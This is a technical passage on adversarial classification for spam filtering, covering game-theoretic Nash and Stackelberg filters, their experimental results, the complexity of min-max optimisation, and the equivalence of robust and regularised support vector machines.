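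Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the mistake and became a co-author of the 2012 paper, which introduces its new proof with the words "Having 'unproven' prior claims". The new proof rescales the rows of M before splitting it. Because the losses have equal curvature, this makes the part containing their second derivatives symmetric, and the proof shows directly that z·Mz is never negative for that part. The proof then adds the part containing the slopes to its transpose, which makes it symmetric too, before computing eigenvalues. These are all positive if λρ exceeds the bound. The remaining part, which contains the leftover curvature of the penalties, can't make z·Mz negative.

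The correction left the old theorem unproven but did not refute it. The theorem would not have covered the new game anyway, because the two losses now rise together for legitimate mail. The new conditions are restrictive, and Brückner and colleagues call the one on curvature crucial. The conditions also rule out the hinge loss, because it has a kink. For their Nash support vector machine, they therefore designed a loss that is zero for scores safely on the correct side, rises in a straight line on the wrong side, and joins the two with a piece of a cosine curve. With equal weights, this version has a unique equilibrium if λ > 1/ρ.

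### Breaking the condition on purpose

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so a game that violates it may still have only one equilibrium. To find out how far a game can violate the condition before this stops being true, Brückner and colleagues computed the equilibrium repeatedly from random starting points, using two methods. The first computes each player's best response to the current pair of moves and takes a step towards both responses. It chooses the step to reduce a weighted sum of how much each player could lower its cost by changing only its own move. This sum reaches zero only at an equilibrium. The second method follows the slopes of the two cost functions.

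The test used samples of 400 messages with equal weights, for ρ = 1, 4, 16 and 64 and several values of λ. Whenever λ was at least 1/ρ, all runs reached the same filter, within numerical precision. They still agreed when λ was too small by a factor of 2 or 4. At larger factors, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The paper's text gives these larger factors as 8 and 16, but the legend of the accompanying graph implies 16 and 64.

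The condition therefore seems somewhat stricter than necessary, though agreement between ten runs cannot rule out a second equilibrium that is hard to reach. The failures are more informative, because they indicate that a learner who chooses λ only to fit past mail could leave the region where the game has only one equilibrium. Ordinary logistic regression did not match the equilibrium filter in any of these settings.

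### When the learner commits first

In the Stackelberg game the attacker no longer has to know the learner's costs or guess which equilibrium the learner has in mind, because it sees w before acting. The learner solves the bilevel problem

min over w of Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ\*, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², subject to (x₁\*, …, xₙ\*) minimising A(w, ·),

where ℓ is the learner's loss. Problems of this type are hard in general, but Brückner and Scheffer proved a theorem that simplifies this one considerably.

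They start with the attacker. For a fixed w, the attacker's cost is a sum with one part per message, so it can treat each message separately. Any change at right angles to w costs something and leaves the score as it was. The best change must therefore lie along w. To see how long it should be, let σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is the slope of the attacker's logistic loss at score s. At the minimum, the gain from a little more editing equals its cost:

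aᵢ σ(w·xᵢ′) w + (ρ/n)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) = 0.

Solving for the altered message gives

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n aᵢ/ρ) σ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²).

The number τᵢ appears on both sides, but only one value satisfies the equation, because the attacker's cost is strictly convex. The altered message has the score w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². The learner can now put this score into its own objective and solve

min over w and τ₁, …, τₙ of Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

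with the equation for τᵢ as a constraint for each message. The nested optimisation has disappeared. With 400 messages described by 400 numbers each, the attacker's move shrinks from 160,000 unknowns to 400.

The two-word filter from the start has w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so ‖w‖² = 25, and it gives the example message a score of 2. With equal weights and ρ = 4, the score s after the attacker's edit must satisfy s = 2 − (25/4)σ(s), which gives s ≈ −0.44. The attacker changes the features by about (−0.29, −0.39), and the message gets through. With ρ = 8, the new score is about 0.25, and the filter still blocks the message because the heavier penalty on editing leads the attacker to make a smaller change.

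In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer sends a message unaltered when getting it through would take more than it is worth. The logistic attacker accepts a penalty to lower the score even when this doesn't get the message through, which a real spammer would hardly do. With ρ = 4, the attacker would lower a score of 20 to about 13.75. This behaviour results from the convex loss. A loss that counted only blocked messages would describe the spammer better, but the slope equation would no longer identify the best response.

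The theorem holds for any attacker's loss that is convex and has a continuous slope. It assumes that every point in feature space corresponds to some message, which is untrue when the features are whole words, so Brückner describes the result as a relaxed version of the original problem. The single-level problem is not convex, because w and the τᵢ multiply each other, so a standard solver may find only a local optimum. The learner does not need a unique equilibrium, because all equilibria give it the same loss and the attacker responds to whichever filter it sees.

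Brückner and Scheffer tried three losses for the attacker: the logistic loss, a linear loss, and a worst-case loss that is the negative of the learner's. The last two give known types of support vector machine. The theorem does not cover the worst-case loss, because a loss and its negative can both be convex only if they are straight lines.

### An editing price that past mail does not reveal

Each of these filters needs a value for ρ. Brückner and colleagues hoped to estimate it from recent mail, assuming that spammers had already changed their behaviour between the oldest messages and somewhat newer ones. They trained the Nash filters on 400 of the 2,000 oldest messages, tuned λ and ρ on 400 of the next 2,000, and kept the rest for testing.

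Tuning brought the learner's parameter λ close to its best value, but not the attacker's parameter ρ. Changing ρ had almost no effect on performance on the tuning mail, although the parameters mattered much more on the later test mail. The authors concluded that one could hardly estimate ρ without labelled examples of the future mail or some other knowledge of the attacker. For the remaining experiments they fixed ρ at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, values that did reasonably well on the tuning mail for many settings of λ.

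This weakens the case for equilibrium play. The theory assumes that both players know both cost functions, but here the learner could not recover even one parameter of the attacker's. The learner also cannot be sure that the equilibrium is unique, because the condition λ ≥ 1/ρ depends on the attacker's true ρ. A learner who overestimates the cost of editing may believe the game has one equilibrium when it has several. Globerson and Roweis's deletion filter has a similar problem, since its K must also come from past data, but K is easier to interpret because it is a number of words.

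### Tests against an equilibrium attacker

The 2011 and 2012 papers use the same four email collections. The largest holds 169,612 messages that a service provider collected from 2007 to 2010. The others are 128,117 messages from public mailing lists, with spam from the same years; 108,178 private messages, including the authors' own; and 75,496 messages from TREC 2007, a public spam-filtering benchmark that spans only about three months. Between 65 and 77 percent of the messages are spam, according to Brückner. Each filter learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages taken from the older mail. The papers score filters by F-measure, which is 1 for a perfect filter and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that is blocked).

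In one experiment Brückner and colleagues simulated the attacker. The learner trained either ordinary logistic regression or the Nash version. The attacker, working from a different sample of 400 messages, either left them alone or altered them as the equilibrium prescribes. The averages over 100 repetitions were:

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Nash, attacked |
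|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the service provider's mail, the Nash filter lowered the F-measure by 0.033 without an attack and raised it by 0.013 with one. A learner who wants the highest average F-measure should therefore use it only if an attack is more than about 70 percent likely. For the mailing lists, the threshold is about 14 percent. The Nash support vector machine had a smaller loss on the provider's mail when there was no attack. It scored 0.939 with or without an attack, while the ordinary support vector machine fell from 0.955 to 0.928.

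These tests favoured the Nash filters in one respect, because the simulated attacker had exactly the costs that the learner assumed. They may also have understated the weakness of the ordinary filters, because the attacker used its equilibrium strategy, which is the best response to the Nash filter. A spammer who had studied the ordinary filter might have found a more damaging change.

### Tests on later mail

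The other experiments involve no simulated attack. Each type of filter was trained 20 times, and the filters were compared in each of 20 consecutive periods of later mail from each collection. That makes 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. A filter wins a comparison if its F-measure is higher by a statistically significant margin, and the remaining comparisons are draws. The table gives wins and losses for the filter named in each row. The robust support vector machine is Teo and colleagues' version, with an attacker who scales features in the 2011 tests and deletes them in the 2012 tests.

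| Filter | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Robust support vector machine | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic attacker (2011) | 69:6 | 57:5 | 30:18 | 16:14 |
| Stackelberg, linear attacker (2011) | 54:6 | 48:6 | 23:20 | 17:33 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case attacker (2011) | 50:8 | 29:0 | 10:39 | 2:57 |
| Nash logistic regression (2011) | 72:0 | 72:0 | 40:6 | – |
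| Nash logistic regression (2012) | 57:8 | 59:5 | 57:5 | – |
| Nash support vector machine (2012) | 65:2 | 71:2 | 57:3 | 30:22 |

In both papers, filters that allowed for an attacker with its own objective clearly beat ordinary ones. Brückner and colleagues also trained a filter with the same smooth loss as the Nash support vector machine but no attacker. It lost to the Nash version by 2 to 74, so the smooth loss does not explain the Nash version's success.

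The worst-case Stackelberg filter did better than the ordinary filters but lost to Nash logistic regression by 2 to 57. One likely reason is that its attacker tries to make the learner misclassify every message, and so disguises legitimate mail as spam as readily as it disguises spam as legitimate mail. There was no such gap in the 2009 tests, where the attacker with the opposite loss could alter only spam. The poor result is therefore evidence against this worst-case model more than against caution in general.

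The order of moves made little difference, with the logistic Stackelberg filter and Nash logistic regression finishing almost level at 16 to 14. But the tests could show little about move order because they used recorded mail, whose senders had reacted to the filters of their own day and never saw the ones under test. The experiments measure how well a filter trained on old mail copes with newer mail, which changes for many reasons besides evasion. On the TREC collection, which covers the shortest period, the game-based filters had little or no advantage. The paper attributes this to training and test mail that were nearly alike.

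Small differences in the table also call for some caution. On the same four collections, logistic regression beat the ordinary support vector machine by 44 to 6 in 2011 but lost by 2 to 40 in 2012. The two papers chose their parameters differently, which apparently reversed the ranking. The 30 to 22 result between the two Nash filters could easily change too. Wins over both ordinary filters by margins of 50 or more appear in both papers and are much harder to attribute to the choice of parameters.

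The advantage of the game-based filters also depended on the amount of training mail. Tests on the service provider's collection used between 50 and 3,200 training messages. The game-based filters were furthest ahead with the smallest samples, and the gap narrowed as the samples grew. Lowd and Meek's filters learned from 500,000 messages, far more than these tests used. Larger samples also widened the difference in computing time between the games and ordinary training.

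## Why solving the games is expensive

Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters and the later Nash filters both took much longer to train than ordinary ones. In the 2012 tests with 50 to 3,200 emails, Brückner and colleagues found that one of their two solvers needed up to 150 times as long as ordinary training, and the other often needed several thousand iterations. Besides these measurements of particular programs on particular emails, there are theorems about what no program can do quickly in the worst case, which a given spam filter may or may not resemble.

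### A new version of every message

In ordinary training, the learner chooses one weight per feature. In the game, the attacker also chooses a new version of every training message, so n messages with m features add n times m unknowns. The service provider's mail has 541,713 features, so with a sample of 400 messages the attacker would have about 217 million numbers to choose.

Both papers reduce this with a kernel PCA map, which describes each message by n numbers instead of m and preserves the inner products between all training messages. The map leaves out nothing that either player needs, because the attacker's best change runs along w, which is a combination of training messages. Brückner and Scheffer got the same solution with and without the map, and found that using it was generally fastest if n was not too large. The attacker now has n² unknowns, which is 2,500 for 50 messages, 10.24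 million for 3,200, and would be almost 29 billion for the provider's whole collection of 169,612.

### Nested problems and measured times

The solver that steps towards both players' best responses took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. It needs only a few iterations, but in each one it must solve several optimisation problems. It first computes both best responses, then tries the full step, a fifth of it, a twenty-fifth and so on, until a step sufficiently shrinks the amount by which the players could still reduce their losses by changing their moves. To measure that amount at each trial point, the solver must compute both best responses again.

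The other solver follows the slopes of the cost functions and has no inner problems. The obvious method, in which each player takes a small step down its own slope, can fail even on very easy problems. Suppose the learner picks a number u and wants the product uv to be small, while the attacker picks v and wants it to be large. The stable pair is u = v = 0. If the players start at u = 1 and v = 0 and always move by 0.1 times the slope, they slowly spiral away from the stable pair. The extragradient method, which Brückner and colleagues used, takes such a step as a trial, then moves from the original point using the slopes at the trial point. The players then spiral inwards, but with steps of this size they need more than 900 iterations to come within 0.01 of the stable pair.

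The spam tests took thousands of iterations partly because the stopping rule was strict. Both solvers ran until the squared change between iterations was at most 10⁻¹⁴, which is far more precision than a spam filter needs. A looser rule would probably have saved a lot of time. Neither solver was clearly faster in the tests.

Brückner and Scheffer had timed their Stackelberg filters on the same range of sample sizes in 2011. The fastest game-based filter was the one with a linear attacker, because the slope of a linear loss is the same everywhere. With equal weights, the attacker therefore lowers every message's score by ‖w‖²/ρ. For the two-word filter with w = (3, 4) and ρ = 4, the drop is always 25/4 = 6.25. The learner can put this drop directly into its own loss, so it doesn't have to solve an equation for the attacker. The simplification made the filter less accurate on later mail, where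 it beat the logistic version in 10 comparisons and lost in 23.

Larger samples widened the gap in computing time and narrowed the games' advantage in accuracy, so the games were most worthwhile for a learner with a few hundred labelled messages. A large provider would need the most extra computing time and would probably gain the least accuracy, although neither paper tested samples of more than 3,200.

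### Limits on the attacker's edits

In the Stackelberg game, the learner needs to know how the attacker's response will change if w changes a little. Limits on the attacker's edits can make that question unanswerable at some values of w. Take a message in which "winner" has a frequency of 1, and an attacker with a linear loss and ρ = 4. If the word has weight w, the attacker would like to reduce the frequency to 1 − w/4. But a frequency cannot be negative, so the best response is max(0, 1 − w/4), and the word contributes

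w · max(0, 1 − w/4)

to the score. This contribution rises to 1 at w = 2, falls to 0 at w = 4 and then stays at 0, because the spammer has removed the word altogether. At w = 4 the slope jumps from −1 to 0, so the function has no derivative there. Every limit on every message can add a kink of this kind, and a method that follows slopes may be misled at each one.

Brückner and Scheffer cite Robert Jeroslow's 1985 paper for the result that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Kinks alone do not make a problem NP-hard, but a linear bilevel problem can also force the leader to make a yes-or-no choice. For example, suppose the leader chooses u between 0 and 1, and the follower chooses the largest t that satisfies t ≤ u and t ≤ 1 − u. The follower's answer is the smaller of u and 1 − u, which is 0 only if u is exactly 0 or 1. If the leader's objective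 penalises t heavily enough, the leader will therefore choose 0 or 1. With many such variables, the leader's problem can encode other NP-hard problems.

General-purpose methods for bilevel problems replace the follower's optimisation with the conditions that its solution must satisfy. For each limit on the follower's choice, either the solution lies exactly at the limit or the limit has no effect on it. With k limits there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so the methods relax these conditions and accept an approximate solution. Brückner and Scheffer warn that such methods may not converge even to a local optimum and are suitable only for small problems. Their theorem avoids this difficulty by letting the attacker reach any point in feature space, including points with negative word frequencies.

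Some Stackelberg games can be solved efficiently, which is consistent with Jeroslow's theorem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) consider NP-hardness a severe limit on the use of these games, but the version they study in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, which uses squared-error losses, can be solved in polynomial time.

### Whole words

Real spammers add and delete whole words, so the number of possible messages is enormous, but the best response can still be easy to find. If the filter is linear and every change costs the same, the attacker can rank the changes by their effect, as in Globerson and Roweis's deletion game, and only has to choose how many to make. Unequal costs turn this into the knapsack problem that Dalvi and colleagues solved by rounding. The problem is harder still if the filter also scores pairs of words, because the effect of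 deleting one word then depends on which others remain. The attacker has to minimise a quadratic function of binary variables, which is NP-hard in general.

The restriction to whole words also makes the game harder to solve, even when the spammer's response is easy to compute. Suppose the spammer can delete only one of two words. The spammer deletes the word with the larger weight, which is the second word if the weights are (3, 4) and the first if they are (4, 3). When the weights are nearly equal, a tiny change in the filter can switch which word the spammer deletes. If both players move at once, there may be no equilibrium, because the learner wants to rely on the word that the spammer leaves in, and the spammer wants to delete the word that the learner relies on.

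Brückner and colleagues' existence proof requires a convex set of possible messages, so their attacker can delete half a word. Turning the attacker's altered message back into an actual email can also be hard. For filters that use a kernel (a measure of similarity between messages) instead of explicit features, it may require another non-convex optimisation. But the learner can skip that step because it needs only the filter.

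### Equilibria that exist but are hard to find

NP-hardness is the natural measure of difficulty for questions whose answer may be no. Under Brückner and colleagues' conditions, an equilibrium always exists, and the difficulty lies in finding it. Computer scientists use another class, PPAD, for many problems of this kind. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) defines PPAD through a puzzle called End-of-the-Line. In the puzzle, arrows join 2ᴺ points, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. One known point has an arrow out but none in, so a path starts there. The path must end somewhere, so a second endpoint exists, but following the arrows to it could take almost 2ᴺ steps, which is more than 10³⁰ for N = 100.

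A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Nobody knows such a method. PPAD-hardness is somewhat weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because a fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve every PPAD problem quickly, but the reverse may not hold.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the players' payoffs are not exact opposites, even with only two players who each have a finite list of moves. If the payoffs are exact opposites, a polynomial-time method exists. Giving the attacker its own aims can therefore make the game harder to solve in principle, as well as more realistic. Brückner and colleagues' games avoid this difficulty if they satisfy the uniqueness conditions, including the lower bound on λρ. The same conditions guarantee that the extragradient method converges to the equilibrium, but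 they do not limit the number of iterations.

#### Min-max problems

Zero-sum games with continuous moves are easy to solve when the loss is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the attacker's. Otherwise, there may be no stable pair of choices. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a simple example. The learner picks u and the attacker picks v, both between 0 and 1, and the loss is (u − v)². No pair is stable because the learner always wants to match v and the attacker always wants to move away from u. For games without the convex-concave structure, deciding whether even an approximately stable pair exists is NP-hard.

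Daskalakis and colleagues therefore also studied a weaker goal, a pair from which neither player can gain more than a small tolerance by moving a short distance. If the distance is short enough for the tolerance, such a pair always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, the number of steps needed to find a comparable local solution grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks. If each step lowers the objective, the search can't return to an earlier point. When two players have opposing objectives, neither objective need improve from step to step, so the players can cycle, as the filter and the spammers did in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game.

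The 2020 proof required joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may do. This makes it less relevant to secure learning, where a filter's weights do not restrict what a spammer may type. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and extended it to bilinear objectives, which are linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed, but it kept the joint constraints. The case with separate constraints remained open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the only constraint is that every variable lies between 0 and 1.

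Hardness proofs for Nash equilibria often make one player imitate the other. Bernasconi and Castiglioni could not use this device, because in a zero-sum game the imitated player would gain by moving away. They instead built a loss function from two PPAD-hard problems so that any approximately stable pair gives a solution to at least one of them.

Stronger results followed within months. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) showed that methods that can only query the loss's value and slope at chosen points need exponentially many queries in the number of variables, even for moderate accuracy. This result does not rely on any unproven assumption about PPAD, and it holds even with unlimited computation between queries. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues,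 2026) then showed that the problem is already PPAD-hard for quadratic objectives, even if each variable appears in at most three terms. Linear objectives are easy. Objectives that are non-convex for the learner but concave for the attacker also remain manageable, with a running time polynomial in the number of variables and in 1 divided by the tolerance.

In October 2026, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues extended the hardness results to games in which each player controls a single number. Their paper, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proves that no method can reach high precision in time polynomial in the number of digits unless every problem in CLS, a class inside PPAD, can be solved in polynomial time. It also proves that a deterministic method limited to queries needs at least on the order of 1/√tolerance of them. For a tolerance of one millionth,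 that is roughly a thousand queries, so this bound is a minor obstacle to training a filter compared with the exponential bound for games with many variables.

It is less clear how much these theorems matter for a particular classifier. They concern pairs of moves that are stable for both players, but a learner who commits first only needs the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. With the loss (u − v)², that choice is u = ½, which limits the loss to ¼ even though no stable pair exists. The proofs also use loss functions designed to encode logical circuits. A robust support vector machine is also outside the convex-concave case, because the hinge loss is convex in the attacker's change, but the dual norm gives the worst change directly.

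### The worst input to a neural network

For a neural network, even the attacker's half of the problem is hard to solve exactly. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network can produce a given kind of output from inputs within given limits. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check.

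A small network shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and conditions such as "A or B or not C". Let the inputs a, b and c be numbers between 0 and 1. The expression

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if a + b + (1 − c) is at least 1, and is smaller otherwise. The network adds up one such expression for each condition. For each input it also adds

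max(0, a − ½) + max(0, ½ − a),

which reaches its maximum of ½ only if a is exactly 0 or 1. Now let the attacker start with every input at ½ and change each by up to ½, aiming for the highest possible output. The output can reach its ceiling only if some set of yes-or-no answers satisfies every condition. An attacker who could always find the worst input quickly could therefore solve every puzzle of this type quickly, and these puzzles are NP-hard.

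If the attacker knew which units would output 0 and which would not, the network would reduce to a linear function and the worst input would be easy to find. But k units have up to 2ᵏ such patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Exact methods can rule out many patterns without checking them, but no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

In practice, attackers search for harmful inputs by following the gradient of the network's output, which Biggio and Roli call straightforward for differentiable models. A successful search proves that the network is vulnerable, but a failed one proves little because it may have missed a worse input. If a learner trains against the attacks that a search finds, the true worst-case loss can therefore be higher than the loss in training.

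The outer problem is difficult too. Daskalakis and colleagues note that min-max training of deep networks is often unstable, with parameters that oscillate or diverge. The hardness theorems make this instability less surprising, but they do not show that hardness caused any particular failure. Biggio and Roli describe a related obstacle in poisoning, where the attacker moves first. An attacker can replace a simpler model's training problem with its optimality conditions and compute gradients from those, but for deep networks this takes too much computation and gives unstable gradients.

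### Too many possible attacks, and uncertain motives

Biggio and Roli identify scale as a major weakness of game-based defences. With high-dimensional data, generating enough attack samples to represent what attackers could do may take too much computation. A vocabulary of 1,000 words, for example, allows more than 8 trillion ways to change exactly five of them. This criticism applies most directly to learners that retrain on simulated attacks. It applies less to Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter, which computes one best response per message instead of sampling, although their measured times show that it has a different scaling problem.

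Biggio and Roli also object that secure learning, unlike a board game, has no well-defined rules, and that real attackers may not have the objectives assumed in the models. A faster computer would not help, because an exact equilibrium against the wrong attacker could be less useful than a rough solution against a plausible one. Brückner and colleagues could not even estimate the attacker's editing cost from past mail. Biggio and Roli sensibly suggest checking the assumed objective against observed attacks and revising it, but this works only after some attacks have occurred.

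Some researchers regard robust optimisation as more efficient than solving the games. For linear support vector machines, a formula replaces the search for the attacker's most damaging change. This removes most of the computation, but the learner still has to choose the norm and the budget that limit the attacker's changes.

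## The 2009 proof that a robust support vector machine is a regularised one

Researchers had known since the 1990s that, in regression, preparing for the worst case can amount to adding a penalty. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, considered a learner who predicts the targets y by Xw, where each row of the table X is one training input, and who knows X and y only up to some error. Suppose the errors have a total size of at most ρ, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The greatest length that the vector y − Xw can then reach is

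‖y − Xw‖ + ρ√(‖w‖² + 1).

The second term grows with the weights, so El Ghaoui and Lebret interpreted their method as Tikhonov regularisation, which is least squares with a penalty on the length of w. In the robust version, the size of the errors sets the strength of the penalty, which learners otherwise tend to choose by trial. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, showed that errors acting on each feature separately lead instead to the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, examined when robust and regularised regression coincide.

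Classification is less straightforward because the hinge loss has a flat part. If a message lies well on the correct side of the boundary, a small change to it does not increase the learner's loss, so an attacker can waste part of the budget. Xu and colleagues proved in 2009 that a penalty can still replace the attacker exactly if the messages share one budget. Dimitris Bertsimas and Apostolos Fertis found the linear version independently in 2008. Fertis calls the two discoveries simultaneous in his 2009 doctoral thesis, *A robust optimization approach to statistical estimation problems*.

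### The theorem

Training data are separable if some linear classifier puts every training message on its correct side. The theorem concerns data that are not. Let hᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) be the ordinary hinge loss of message i, let ‖w‖\* be the dual norm of w, and let c be the shared budget. Then for every choice of w and b,

max over Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = Σᵢ hᵢ + c‖w‖\*.

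The left-hand side is the attacker's inner problem, with a separate unknown change for every message, while the right-hand side contains no attacker. Because the two sides are equal at every w and b, they have the same minimum, and the same classifiers achieve it. A learner who starts with no penalty and trains against this attacker therefore gets the classifier that ordinary training with the penalty c‖w‖\* would produce. Any other penalty r(w, b) that the learner already uses appears on both sides. Training now takes about as long as for an ordinary support vector machine.

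The standard support vector machine penalises the squared length of w, (λ/2)‖w‖², instead of the length. Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent once the learner adjusts the coefficient. At the best w, the slope of the penalty balances the slope of the losses. Along w, the squared penalty has slope λ‖w‖ and the penalty c‖w‖ has slope c, so the same w solves both problems if c = λ‖w‖. For example, if a learner trains with λ = 0.1 and gets the weights (3, 4), whose length is 5, the resulting filter is also the robust filter for a shared Euclidean budget of 0.5. Anyone who trains a standard support vector machine on non-separable data therefore also chooses a budget, but learns its size only after training.

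### Why the two sides are equal

The proof fixes w and b and first shows that the attacker can reach the value on the right. Since no linear classifier separates the data, at least one message is not on its correct side. Its loss is at least 1, so it lies on the sloping part of the hinge, where each unit by which the attacker worsens the score adds a unit of loss. The attacker uses the whole budget to move this message in the direction that worsens its score most. By the definition of the dual norm, this worsens the score, and so raises the loss, by c‖w‖\*. The other messages' losses do not change.

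No other plan does more damage. Suppose the attacker changes message i by an amount cᵢ, where the cᵢ add up to at most c. The score of message i worsens by at most cᵢ‖w‖\*. A hinge loss never rises faster than the score worsens, so hᵢ also rises by at most cᵢ‖w‖\*. The total loss over all messages therefore rises by at most c‖w‖\*.

The first half of this argument uses only plans that alter a single message, and the second half covers every way of splitting the budget. The result therefore holds for any rule that allows all the single-message plans and stays within the budget. One such rule lets the attacker change only one message, of its choice, by up to c. Another example from Xu and colleagues is the limit Σᵢ √(c‖δᵢ‖) ≤ c, which allows less total change when the attacker spreads it over several messages. An attacker who changes two messages equally may change each by only c/4, half as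 much in total as when altering one. All these attackers lead to the same penalty, because concentrating on one misclassified message is always among the best plans.

The proof also depends on the shape of the hinge loss. The logistic loss, which many of the game-based filters used, always rises by less than the score falls, so the second half of the proof still works but the first half fails. The penalty formula is then only an upper bound, though a close one for badly misclassified messages. For example, if a misclassified message's score falls from −2 to −4.5, a drop of 2.5, its logistic loss rises by about 2.38.

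### Two messages and one budget

The two-word filter with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the example message (1, 1) a score of 2 and blocks it. Now add a second spam message, (1, 0), which contains "free" but not "winner". Its score is −2, so it gets through, and its hinge loss is 3. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 can lower a score by at most 2.5. The attacker has these options:

| How the attacker spends the budget | Loss of the blocked message (1, 1) | Loss of the delivered message (1, 0) | Total |
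|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shared 0.5, all on the blocked message | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Shared 0.5, half on each message | 0.25 | 4.25 | 4.5 |
| Shared 0.5, all on the delivered message | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Separate 0.5 for each message | 1.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

The worst total under the shared budget is 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, which matches the theorem. Attacking the blocked message is less damaging because the first 0.2 of the change lowers its score from 2 to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero. If the shared budget limits the largest change to any single feature instead of the Euclidean length, the dual norm is 7 and the worst total is 6.5. If it limits the sum of the changes over all features, the dual norm is 4 and the worst total is 5.

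Two spam messages on their own are separable, since a filter that blocks everything classifies both correctly. The equality still holds here, because for a given w and b the proof needs only one misclassified message.

### A separate budget for every message

With a per-sample budget of ε, the attacker can solve the problem for each message separately. The worst total loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖\*).

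The norm is now inside the hinge. In the example, the blocked message contributes max(0, 1 − 2 + 2.5) = 1.5 and the delivered one 1 + 2 + 2.5 = 5.5, for a total of 7. Moving the norm outside, as if it were a penalty, gives Σᵢ hᵢ + nε‖w‖\* for n messages, or 3 + 2 × 2.5 = 8. The total is 1 higher because the penalty also counts the blocked message's fall from 2 to 1, which causes no hinge loss. The penalty formula is correct for per-sample budgets only if no message lies beyond the margin on its correct side.

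The learner's problem is still convex, because the expression inside the maximum is a linear function of w and b plus a norm, and the maximum of a convex function and zero is convex. *Robust SVM Optimization in Banach spaces* (2022) writes the same idea as one constraint per training point, requiring the lowest score over all permitted versions of the point to reach the margin minus an allowance for errors. No fixed penalty on w has the same effect, however, because a message whose score is on the correct side by more than 1 + ε‖w‖\* contributes nothing to the loss. How strongly large weights are penalised therefore depends on how many messages fall short of that threshold.

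Xu and colleagues argue for the shared budget because per-sample budgets make the learner too cautious. To cover every attack that a shared budget of c allows, a learner with per-sample budgets must give each message the full c, so the coefficient on the norm can be as large as n × c. They also cite a 2007 finding by Trafalis and Gilbert that, when the disturbance is neutral noise, an ordinary regularised classifier often does better than one trained with per-sample budgets. The theorem of Xu and colleagues offers an explanation, since independent errors in a thousand measurements seldom all point in the most harmful direction.

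That argument is much weaker for spam. A spammer's software can apply the same trick to every message, and altering one message does not limit how much it can alter the next. Per-sample budgets therefore seem a more realistic model of evasion than the shared budget that yields the equivalence. The learner can still use a plain penalty as a safe substitute. The total of 8 in the example is the exact worst case for an attacker with a shared budget of 1, who would use it all on the delivered message. More generally, a shared budget of nε allows everything that per-sample budgets of ε allow, so training with the penalty nε‖w‖\* minimises an upper bound on the per-sample worst case. Dividing by n gives the average hinge loss plus ε‖w‖\*, whose coefficient does not depend on the number of messages.

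### Test data as altered training data

Xu and colleagues use this upper bound to explain why penalties help even when nobody is attacking. They treat the test messages as altered copies of the training messages. Suppose both sets contain m messages from the same distribution over a bounded region with d features. Xu and colleagues divide the region into boxes with sides of length c/√d, so that any two messages in the same box are at most c apart. They then pair each training message with an unused test message that has the same label and is in the same box, if there is one. As m grows, the share of unpaired messages shrinks to zero.

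Each paired test message is a training message that has moved by at most c. The total loss on the paired messages is therefore no more than the worst case for per-sample budgets of c. It follows that

test error rate ≤ unpaired share + c‖w‖ + average training hinge loss.

The bound holds for all linear classifiers at once and does not involve the usual measures of how flexible a class of classifiers is. Xu and colleagues use a kernel version of it to prove that a support vector machine with a sufficiently rich, smooth kernel approaches the lowest possible error rate as the training set grows, if the learner reduces c slowly enough.

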